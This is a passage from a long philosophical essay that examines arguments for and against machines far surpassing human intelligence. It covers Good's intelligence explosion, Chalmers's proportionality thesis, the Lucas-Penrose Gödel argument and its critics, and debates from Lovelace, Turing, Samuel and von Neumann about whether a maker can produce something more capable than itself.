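None of these difficulties changes the fact that brains exist and are made of ordinary matter. Newton did his physics with one. So unless dualists are right that something besides matter was involved, the laws of nature allow some arrangement of matter to do physics as well as Newton did. This is far better evidence than anyone has had that a perpetual motion machine is possible, and it refutes any argument that would rule out human-level intelligence in every physical system.

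The existence of brains does not show that people can build one. The Sun has released energy by nuclear fusion for more than four billion years, so fusion is physically possible, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without completing a commercial power station. Moravec chose flight, an example in which the imitators succeeded. Most people would probably guess that thinking is more like flight than fusion, but that guess has to draw on what engineers have learned about thinking, because a natural example existed for both flight and fusion.

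The existence of brains also does not prove that anything can far surpass them, just as a swallow's flight does not prove that supersonic flight is possible. Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses any human intellect, so his defenders have to argue from indirect evidence. People differ widely in intellectual achievement although their brains are much alike, and it would be odd if the cleverest person so far had reached the limit of what matter can do. Evolution also worked under constraints that an engineer does not share, including the size of the head that a body can carry. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper bound on intelligence.

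The most direct way to surpass a brain is to run a copy of it faster. If engineers ran an accurate copy of Newton's brain a million times as fast as the original, it would do fifty years' thinking in under half an hour. Good expected components to have that speed advantage. This would require only the copy and fast enough hardware, with no new discovery about intelligence. In his reply, Chalmers imagined a being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

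Good's definition concerns intellectual activities, and a Newton who could spend what felt like a thousand years on each problem would surely do many of them far better than the original. This is true even if, as a critic may answer, the two have the same intelligence and one just runs faster. Chalmers himself did not count speed alone as intelligence in his 2010 argument. The faster Newton might do all of these activities only a little better, though, if it ran out of ideas after the first fifty years or had to wait for experiments to finish.

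### From human level to far beyond

Chalmers's own argument for going beyond the human level depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people have no obvious way to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Programmers can usually improve a program they have written. They can also improve a learning procedure or train it for longer, and do much the same with artificial evolution. Brain emulation differs from these methods because making an already accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

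Emulation is the best argument that people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, but it is the one artificial method on Chalmers's list that does not obviously lead any further. Someone convinced by emulation alone has good reason to believe in machines as intelligent as Newton, perhaps faster than he was, but less reason to believe in minds of a better design. Chalmers noticed this problem and answered that people could modify the emulations, or study them to learn how intelligence works and then use another method. That seems plausible, because a researcher can change one connection in a simulated brain, see what happens and change it back, which no surgeon can do with a patient. But his answer still depends on what the research would find.

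The last step, from slightly above the human level to far above it, uses Good's idea that a better designer makes a better machine. Chalmers spelled out the assumption behind this idea and called it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundred-fold increase. (This assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10% more" means something.) He supported the thesis with the example of Turing, whose advantage over an average person was small in absolute terms but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example shows that a small advantage can lead to a much better product, but it doesn't show that a designer can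 make something more intelligent than itself, because Turing's computer was not more intelligent than he was.

Everything then depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If they halve each time, as in the series Chalmers considered (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, so the machines would stay near the human level. But if each gain were 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, even though the gains keep shrinking. It would take more than 600 generations to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

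The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the first kind of series as an objection to Chalmers, since exponentially shrinking gains reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. This correctly defends the argument's logic, but McDermott can still deny that the improvements will stay that large. Chalmers conceded that the question depends on how design ability grows with intelligence, and that he had no "knockdown argument" that vastly superhuman machines are possible. He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, which defines a superteacher as one whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains can absorb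 only so much. A defender of Good has to explain why machine design will not reach a similar limit, and the usual explanation is that a machine can be enlarged, unlike a pupil's brain.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the assumption of sustained growth. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed people. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and manufacturers kept chips improving only by spending far more labour and money. This is a strong objection to a fast explosion but a weaker one to the claim that such a machine can be built. Chip capacity still doubled about every two years over that period, a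 roughly three-million-fold increase. If ideas get harder to find, a machine that far surpasses people would take longer to build, but it is ruled out only if the useful ideas run out or become unaffordable first. Thorstad argues that advocates of an explosion have not given strong enough reasons to expect one, not that it is physically impossible.

Another weakness of Chalmers's argument is that it doesn't establish that a machine would surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, as Good's definition requires. Chalmers allowed that there may be no single quantity called intelligence, and restated the argument for particular abilities. A machine skilled at programming might create a better programmer, which might do the same in turn, and other kinds of reasoning might improve along with programming. He said it was an open question how many would. The process could end in a machine that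 far surpasses people at science but is no better than they are at judging a quarrel.

### Bowden's objection

Bowden objected to the whole enterprise on grounds of cost, remarking that human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good heard a similar remark from a speaker at a meeting of engineers, and took it as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. On cost alone, Bowden was plainly right. Good himself estimated that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would cost a hundred billion dollars, far more than parents spend on a child.

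Good's reply, that double the cost would probably buy an ultraintelligent machine, depends on what such a machine would be worth. He thought it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and suggested valuing it at a million times the worth of Keynes, or 10¹⁷ pounds. Even two hundred billion dollars is less than a millionth of that. Parents cannot get a child who far surpasses Newton by spending twice as much, because human reproduction is not what Chalmers calls an extendible method. Good assumed that engineering would be one.

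Good gave no calculation for "double the cost", and his reply works only if the machine can get well past the human level, so it is not evidence that the machine can do so. If machines could not exceed the level of an ordinary person, Bowden would have had a good case against building the first one. His case against the second would have been weaker, because a manufacturer could reuse the design it had already paid for and copy what the first machine had learned, so the second would not need the twenty years a person takes to grow up.

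Bowden argued against building the machine, but his objection did not deny that engineers could build it. If everyone with money had agreed with him, nobody would have paid for the work and Good's prediction would have failed, but the existence premise could still have been true.

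## The argument from Gödel's theorem, and Good's reply

Bowden complained that the machine would cost too much, but the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine equivalent to a human mind was impossible at any price, because it would conflict with a theorem of mathematical logic. He read his argument to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961). He was attacking mechanism, the thesis that the human mind is, or is equivalent to, a machine that follows rules. Good disagreed, and they argued about it in print for several years. Lucas seemed to have found an intellectual activity that machines cannot perform, and one such activity might be enough to refute the existence premise.

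### Machines and formal systems

A formal system has an alphabet of symbols, some starting strings called axioms, and rules for producing new strings from old ones. The axioms and all the strings that can be produced from them are theorems. A very simple system might have one axiom, "0 = 0", and one rule, which allows an S to be added in front of both sides. Its theorems are "0 = 0", "S0 = S0", "SS0 = SS0" and so on. If S stands for "the number after", these mean that 0 = 0, 1 = 1 and 2 = 2, but a machine can print them without understanding numbers.

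Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to some formal system. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, a record of what the machine does is a proof, and the statements it can print as true are the theorems of the system. The argument also covers a machine that makes some choices at random, as long as it chooses only among steps the rules allow.

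The philosopher Paul Benacerraf, one of Lucas's main critics, accepted this part of the argument. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), he noted that every formal system has a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that prints exactly its theorems, and that every theorem-printing Turing machine has a matching formal system.

### The Gödel sentence

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

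Gödel began by giving every statement a number. Suppose 1 stands for "0", 2 for "=" and 3 for "S". Then "0 = 0" becomes 121 and "S0 = S0" becomes 31231. A proof is a list of statements, and joining their numbers with a 9 gives 121931231 for the two-line proof of "S0 = S0". Gödel used a different code, but it has the same effect. Whether a list of statements is a proof depends only on the properties of a number, which arithmetic can describe. A claim such as "statement 500 has no proof" therefore becomes a claim about whole numbers, though a very long one.

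Gödel then constructed a statement, G, which means that no number is the code of a proof of statement g, where g is the number of G itself. In effect, G means "G has no proof in this system". Giolito (2003), in *Introduction to Lucas's argument against Mechanism by means of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, compares this with the liar's paradox, in which somebody says "What I am asserting is false" and contradicts himself whether it is true or false. Gödel used "unprovable" in place of "false", and this avoids the contradiction:

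1. Suppose the system proves G. Then there is a proof of G, and the proof has a code number.
2. The system can do arithmetic, so it can check that number and prove that G has a proof.
3. But "G has a proof" is the negation of G. The system has now proved both G and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
4. So a consistent system cannot prove G.
5. G means that the system has no proof of G. So if the system is consistent, G is true.

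Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to machines. Any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the person can do something the machine cannot, and that the machine is therefore not an adequate model of the person's mind. He allowed that engineers could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of human thinking, and even to do it better. But he denied that one machine could imitate every piece, just as there is a whole number larger than any given number but none larger than all of them.

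### Good's second computer

Good replied in the *New Scientist* in 1965 but made a mistake about computer storage. He tried again more carefully in *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 1967), where he explained that he had suspected a loophole from the start because he did not believe mathematics could prove a metaphysical conclusion.

He imagined a human operator playing "a game of one-upmanship" against a computer. The operator wins by printing the computer's Gödel sentence. Good called the victory hollow, because Gödel's construction is a procedure that a machine can follow. A second computer, programmed with that procedure, could read the first computer's program and print its Gödel sentence without the operator.

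Lucas had foreseen that somebody would give a machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom. This produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and one can repeat the process as often as one likes. Good used ordinals to describe how far the process can go. Ordinals also appear in a theorem about machines that design machines.

An ordinal is a number that marks a position in an ordering. The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and continue past all the finite numbers. Suppose we list the whole numbers in the usual order but move 0 and 1 to the end: 2, 3, 4, 5, ..., 0, 1. Then 2 is at position 0, 3 is at position 1, and so on. Infinitely many numbers come before 0 in this list, so no finite number can mark its position. Its position is omega, the first ordinal after all the finite ones. The last number, 1, is at position omega + 1.

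One can arrange improved programs in the same order:

- Program 0 proves theorems of ordinary arithmetic. It cannot print its own Gödel sentence, G0.
- Program 1 has G0 as an extra axiom, so it prints G0, but it cannot print its own Gödel sentence, G1.
- Program 2 has G1 as well but cannot print G2, and so on through all the finite numbers.
- Program omega prints the theorems of all these programs by taking them in turn: one theorem from program 0, then one each from programs 0 and 1, then one each from 0, 1 and 2. It prints every one of G0, G1, G2 and the rest. But it is still a single program of finite length, so it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot print.
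- Program omega + 1 has that sentence as an extra axiom.

The series continues through omega + 2 and far beyond. Good believed that a well-written program could go as far along it as any human being. He thought it useless for Lucas to say that people can always improve on a given program. If Lucas could describe how to make the improvement, a programmer could write a program to do it, and if he could not, he had not made a case. The only reason Good knew of to think that nobody could mechanise creative thought was that nobody had done it yet, and he considered that reason weak.

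Good was right that machines can carry out Gödel's construction. But a program that improves other programs also has a Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument applies to it as well.

### The matching game

Lucas (1968), in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, answered that Good had treated the argument as the wrong kind of game. In a contest of one-upmanship, the person can outdo any machine and the mechanist can always produce another, so the result is a draw. Lucas had proposed a matching game, in which the mechanist must name one machine and claim that it is equal to a particular person. If the person can recognise a truth that this machine cannot print, the claim is false, even if a second machine can print it. If the mechanist then claims that the second machine is the match, the person can find its Gödel sentence too. Lucas concluded that the mind is "not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly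 unequal".

This is a fair answer to the second computer. Someone who wrongly says that a certain key fits a lock cannot rescue the claim by finding another key that does. But Lucas needed to beat every possible machine, including those nobody has yet described, and Good asked how Lucas knew that he could.

Good continued the argument in *Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring* (1969). According to Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Retrospect* (1990), Good held that he and Lucas should argue about people's ability to recognise new ordinals. Lucas also quotes him as asking for a proof that Lucas personally can always make the improvement. Good said that belief would not be enough, because it is a matter of probability. He thought nobody could give such a proof, since an engineer could use it to design a machine that always made the improvement too.

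Ordinals make this demand more precise. The logicians Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can produce names for all of them, so anyone continuing the series must from time to time invent a new way of naming. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a human being might therefore run out of names, as a machine would. Lucas replied that Hofstadter was assuming what he had to prove, that the mind has a machine's limits. He also said that the mechanist has the harder job, because the mechanist must find a name for some enormous ordinal, while the person only has to add one to it.

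Adding one is easy, however, only for somebody who already knows that the mechanist's program is consistent. Suppose the mechanist hands over a million lines of code without explaining how he arrived at them. If the program is inconsistent, it can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. So the person must establish that the program is consistent before asserting the sentence, and for a program far along the series this may be as hard as recognising a new ordinal. Turing studied series of this kind in 1939 and, as Lucas reports, thought that recognising ordinals took intuition. Lucas's argument requires human intuition to succeed in every case, and neither he nor Turing showed that it does.

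The philosopher David Lewis made a similar objection in 1969. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises it, anyone who could recognise all the truths that repeated use of Gödel's method yields would not be a machine, but there is no reason to think that Lucas could. Lucas answered that he needed only a small part of these truths. That is so for any one machine, but a different machine has a different Gödel sentence, and he has to be able to recognise whichever one he needs.

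Lucas eventually admitted that he could not prove to a determined mechanist that he could always go on. He said that a reasonable person who has "got the hang" of Gödel's argument will be confident of adapting it to new cases, even without a rule for doing so. Such confidence is often justified. A child who has learned to add one to a number is sure that she can do it to any number, because she has a rule that works every time, and a machine can follow that rule too. There is no such rule for naming new ordinals, so confidence there has to rest on past success, and nobody has tested a human being against more than a few machines. Good therefore seems to have had the stronger case, although he showed only that Lucas had no proof, and his own belief that a program could count as far as any human being was also unproved.

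### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The argument also requires a person to know that the machine is consistent, which the machine cannot prove. The five steps that lead to G are ordinary reasoning about numbers, so a formal system can carry them out and prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which no consistent system can do. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

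The machine and the person can therefore both prove "if the machine is consistent, then G". The person can conclude G only by knowing that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the paper came out, according to Lucas (1996), in *The Gödelian Argument*.

One of Lucas's answers was that people can prove a system consistent from outside it. The logician Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic, using principles that arithmetic does not contain. Lucas acknowledged that one can then ask whether those principles are consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is also unclear how anybody could step outside his own mind to check its consistency, as a mathematician can with arithmetic.

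Lucas also argued that people are consistent apart from their mistakes. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove that 2 + 2 = 5. People do not assert just anything, and they usually withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict. This is good evidence that a person is not like a machine that prints every possible statement, but much weaker evidence that a person's beliefs contain no hidden contradiction, since an unnoticed contradiction may do no harm for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and other mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

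A machine can correct its mistakes as well. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved statements on trial and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied in 1961 that if the machine chose its statements by rules, the whole procedure would be another formal system with a Gödel sentence of its own, and if it chose them at random, it would not look intelligent. But a machine that follows rules and revises its answers can settle on a set of answers that no formal system generates. For example, a machine could begin by guessing that every program runs forever and withdraw the guess for each program that halts. It would end up with the right answer for every program, although nobody could tell when it had made its last correction. By Turing's theorem, no formal system has exactly these final answers as its theorems, since such a system would solve the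 halting problem. Gödel's theorem therefore does not apply to them in the direct way that Lucas supposed.

Lucas (1968), in *Satan Stultified*, gives a more ingenious answer to the problem of consistency. He asks the mechanist whether his machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent, and nobody should take it for a model of a mind. If he says no, there is something the machine cannot prove, so it must be consistent. The person then knows that the Gödel sentence is true and has beaten the machine. Lucas thought that a mechanist who could not answer had not prepared his case properly.

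But a mechanist can be right without knowing whether the machine's formal system is consistent. He may have no way to find out, because no general method exists for deciding whether a system of this kind is consistent. If he does know, the person beats the machine only because somebody has given the person that information. A machine that could take the mechanist's word would gain just as much from it. Lucas would call it a different machine afterwards, but by that standard the person has also changed.

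### Benacerraf's unknown program

Benacerraf tried to work out what Gödel's theorems really do rule out. He considered a program, which may be called W, and made three assumptions about it:

- I can prove that W is able to do arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something that I can prove.
- W can prove everything that I can prove.

In his sense of "prove", nobody can prove a falsehood. So the things I can prove never contradict one another, and I can prove this, since I have just shown it. By the second assumption, I can prove that W is consistent. By the third, W can prove it too. But by Gödel's second theorem, W cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So at least one of the three assumptions is false.

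Lucas would reject the third and conclude that he is not a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that one could reject either of the others instead. A program might then match me perfectly, but I could not prove the necessary facts about it, perhaps because it is too complicated for me to recognise as mine. Gödel's theorems are compatible with my being a machine, as long as I cannot find out which one.

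In *Satan Stultified*, Lucas objected that this makes mechanism empty, because a mechanist who will not say which machine a person is has said nothing about that person. This does not follow. The claim that every adult has a definite number of neurons is not empty just because nobody has counted them. Lucas also said that Benacerraf's position was incoherent, since it holds that a person is some machine even though there is an argument against his being any particular one. But each of these arguments requires the person to know that the machine is consistent, and he might be unable to find this out if the mechanist happened to name his own program.

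The complexity is at least partly a practical problem. The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested in 1959 that other mathematicians could help Lucas find the Gödel sentence, and Lucas later added that computers could help too. With enough help he might be able to write the sentence down, but that would not show that it is true. His helpers would also need some way to establish that the program is consistent.

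In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a conclusion closer to Benacerraf's than to Lucas's. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel believed the first, but Gödel claimed only that one or the other must be true.

### The Whiteley sentence

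In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence that Lucas could not assert without contradicting himself: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

Suppose Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he is still consistent, he has done what the sentence says he cannot do, so he has asserted a falsehood. To assert only truths without contradicting himself, he must not assert it. But then the sentence is true, and any reader can assert it without difficulty. Nobody would infer from this that Lucas's readers have a different kind of mind from his.

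A defender of Lucas can answer that Gödel's sentence is an exact statement about whole numbers, while the phrase "consistently assert" in Whiteley's sentence is vague. On this view, Whiteley's sentence may be no more meaningful than the liar's. Lucas stressed in 1990 that Gödel's method avoids the vicious circle in the liar's paradox. The objection is a reasonable ground for doubting that Whiteley's sentence proves anything about human limits.

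The comparison is still useful as a test of Lucas's reasoning. A reader called Mary can assert Lucas's sentence and the corresponding sentence for every other person, but she cannot assert "Mary cannot consistently assert this formula." She may conclude that she is none of those other people, but she would be wrong to conclude that she is not a person. Similarly, someone who can recognise the Gödel sentences of many machines may conclude that he is none of those machines. He can conclude that he is not a machine at all only if he knows that he can recognise the Gödel sentence of every machine.

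### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He considered the work of all mathematicians together, rather than one person at a time as Lucas had, and claimed that no fixed set of rules could account for that work.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument of the second book. Suppose that some formal system, F, captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood, so F must be sound. If we add the assumption "I am F" to F, the enlarged system must be sound as well, so its Gödel sentence is true. I worked this out from the assumption that I am F, so the enlarged system should be able to work it out too. But by Gödel's theorem it cannot, so no formal system captures my powers of reasoning.

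This version improves on Lucas's because nobody has to examine a huge program and find its Gödel sentence, but it does require people to know that their own reasoning is sound. Chalmers thought this assumption was the weakest step and tried to show that it leads to a contradiction whether or not people are machines. Penrose replied that he meant only the results that mathematicians regard as unassailable, since they can correct their mistakes elsewhere. McDermott found this too vague and gave Kempe's proof as an example of how mathematicians work.

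Penrose went beyond Lucas by drawing conclusions about physics. If no computation can reproduce mathematical understanding, and the brain produces that understanding, then something in the brain must be impossible for a computer to simulate. Penrose looked for it in quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and thought a full explanation would need new laws of physics. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such quantum effects to be easy to find. Chalmers asked why quantum processes should explain consciousness any better than computation does. Penrose's conclusions also depend heavily on the argument from Gödel, so there is much less reason to accept them if that argument fails.

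If Penrose were right, nobody could copy a brain by simulating it on a digital computer. This would defeat Chalmers's best argument for a human-level computer, but not his reply that engineers might build a device that uses the same physical process as the brain.

### What the argument would do to Good's definition

Most published replies to Lucas and Penrose have been critical. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls the argument fallacious and "a thoroughly dead horse". Good, Putnam, Benacerraf and Lewis all questioned much the same assumption, although Lucas took comfort from his critics' disagreement about where he had gone wrong. The assumption, which Lucas never established, is that a person can recognise the Gödel sentence of any consistent machine.

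But suppose he was right. Then for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that people can recognise and the machine cannot print. If recognising that truth counts as an intellectual activity, the machine does not surpass people at "all" of them, and no machine can satisfy Good's definition. But if activities are divided that finely, games like noughts and crosses already make the definition impossible to meet. It is more natural to treat mathematics as the activity. A machine that solved a thousand problems that had defeated every mathematician would far surpass them at mathematics, even if they could solve one that it could not.

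Lucas was asking whether a mind and a machine could be the same, so he needed to show only a difference, not that people are superior overall. He wrote in 1961 that machines are undoubtedly better in some respects, and he admitted that the question on which they fail is rather trivial. Good's machine would differ from every human mind anyway, since it would have to be far better. The failure would not obviously prevent an intelligence explosion either, since an engineer does not need to know whether his own Gödel sentence is true to design a faster computer.

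Lucas sometimes suggested that the argument had much wider implications. In his 1996 talk, he compared going beyond a formal system to the way Titian, Bach or Shakespeare broke out of an established style. If machines could not go beyond their rules in a reasonable way, they might fall short in art, science and engineering. But he said only that Gödel's theorem leaves room for this kind of creativity. The theorem does not show that people have it, or that a machine could not produce equally original work by following rules too complicated for anyone to notice.

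Lucas did not rule out an artificial mind. Turing had suggested that machines might change in character above a certain level of complexity, as a pile of nuclear fuel does above its critical size, and Good used the same comparison in 1959. Lucas thought Turing might be right. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* he imagined that people might one day create a mind from a very complicated system of "valves and relays", the electronic parts of the time, and in 1996 he spoke of "something of silicon with a mind of its own". He would not have called it a machine, because he used that word only for things whose behaviour follows from their parts and rules, with at most some random choices. Good was interested in what people could build and what it could do, so an artificial mind that far surpassed human beings would have met his definition whatever Lucas called it. But a program running on an ordinary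 digital computer is a machine in Lucas's sense, however complicated it is, so his concession does not extend to the kind of system most engineers are trying to build.

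## The claim that a maker cannot produce something more intelligent than itself

A more popular objection than Lucas's is that people have to design machines, and a design can contain no more intelligence than its designer had. If this were true of every designer, it would refute both the existence premise and Good's conditional, because people could not build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and such a machine, if it existed anyway, could not design a better one.

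The claim is false if it covers every way of producing something, because parents often have children more intelligent than themselves. Isaac Newton's father, for example, could not sign his own name. People can have children without understanding the brain, so the objection has to be about design, in which the maker decides how the product will work.

### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She said it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Good described the modern form of her remark, that a computer does only what its programmers have told it to do, as a cliché.

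In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark leaves open whether some machine might learn and think for itself, since she was describing only what she had evidence for. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned. He thought this had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

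Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines often surprised him because he predicted their behaviour from hurried calculations and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that the surprise was his own doing and no credit to the machine. But he thought their view rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. For example, the rules of chess are easy to learn and determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody knows whether White can.

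Lovelace's remark is true if it means that a program and its input determine what an ordinary computer will do. That doesn't imply that the programmer could have done the same thing or would recognise the result as correct, because a programmer can specify a search without knowing what it will find.

Turing hoped to avoid writing the program for an adult mind. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that the job would take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead and then teaching it. The experimenters would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and change it. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because the experimenters could often trace the cause of a weakness.

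In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk of 1951, Turing added a test of whether the makers had cheated. They could easily choose lessons that shaped the machine into a form somebody had planned beforehand, which he thought would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. He therefore proposed that the teacher should know nothing detailed about the machine's workings and that the mechanic should take no part in the teaching. If the machine then became intelligent, neither of them would have designed the resulting mind. Turing thought it would probably not take such machines long "to outstrip our feeble powers". He had no such machine to demonstrate, and in 1950 he had admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments.

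### Samuel against Wiener

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat him. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited the program as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", but Samuel disagreed.

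In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He described how a game-playing program can learn. It scores each possible move by weighted factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to look for the weights that best separate wins from losses. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of this a checkers program played markedly better than its programmer. It was still clumsy in the endgame, because it used the same strategy throughout the game.

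Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, come to understand the behaviour of any machine they make. But they might need years to understand what the machine did in seconds, and by then it would be too late to correct it. He also expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, though that level would keep rising.

Samuel answered in *Science* that September, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". He wrote that a machine is not a genie, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, reports his position more fully. Samuel had given the program one routine for remembering positions and their outcomes and another for improving its judgment of positions. He did not dispute that it now beat him consistently, but said it won only because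 its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a man years.

This explains how the program won, but a machine that used fast, unimaginative analysis to far surpass people at everything would still meet Good's definition.

Samuel also said that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine is to simulate. Requiring more understanding is very different from requiring more intelligence. Samuel had to understand how a player might learn from past games, but he did not have to play checkers well. If a designer needs understanding rather than greater intelligence, people who understood learning well enough could build a machine that surpassed them at the things it learned. Samuel seems to have accepted something close to this. He expected people to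 write programs that would instruct one machine to design and build a second, more powerful one, as long as somebody had first shown the machine how to proceed. He scoffed mainly at the idea that machines would acquire a will of their own, which Good did not make a condition of ultraintelligence.

A better point in Samuel's favour is that he chose the factors, so the program could only search among possibilities he had laid out. But a designer can lay out far more possibilities than he can examine. With 20 factors and 10 possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. The designer doesn't know which combination is best, but a program that uses it may play far better than he does.

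Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception to his view, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supports this with an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a billion billion dollars, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That estimate is about a million times too high. At those prices, his figures of 10 billion cells and at most 10,000 connections per cell give a total of about a trillion dollars.

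Other writers thought the whole subject a delusion. Mortimer Taube, a librarian and pioneer of information retrieval, published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961. His main complaint was that enthusiasts presented loose analogies between brains and computers as scientific results, and so had not shown that thinking machines were possible. When Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", he may have had both Taube and Wiener in mind. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation surveyed the hostile opinions in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, reprinted in a 1963 collection, and suggested thinking of intelligence as a continuum along which machines could advance. A designer's own ability is one point on that continuum, so an objector has to explain why machines would stop there.

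Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", though he also noted how many tasks computers had taken over from people.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann had already asked whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, and they appeared as von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the complexity of what an object can do, rather than the number of its parts. He called the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect".

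He noticed that two opposite answers both seem obvious, depending on whether one thinks of machine tools or living things. A lathe is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of the other machine and rules for assembling it. This suggests that a product must be less complicated than its maker. But today's animals descend from far simpler ones that cannot have contained a description of them, which suggests that complication can increase.

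Von Neumann concluded that whether an automaton (a self-operating machine) can make something more complex than itself depends on how many parts it has. Below a certain number, it can make only automata less complex than itself. Above that number, it is possible for one to make others as complex as itself or more so, and then the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". The number depends on what counts as a part. With one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that it would be in the millions, but he had no good estimate. He warned that all this would remain vague until somebody had defined complexity properly.

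He supported the conclusion with a design. Imagine machines floating in a container with an unlimited supply of parts:

1. Machine A builds any machine from a coded description of it, which it uses up in the process.
2. Machine B turns one description into two copies.
3. A control unit, C, makes B copy a description and then makes A build from one of the copies. Finally it attaches the other copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.
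4. Give A, B and C a description of themselves, and they will build another A + B + C with its own description attached. The machine has reproduced itself.
5. Now let D be any other machine, and give A, B and C a description of A + B + C + D. The offspring will have a D, which the parent did not.

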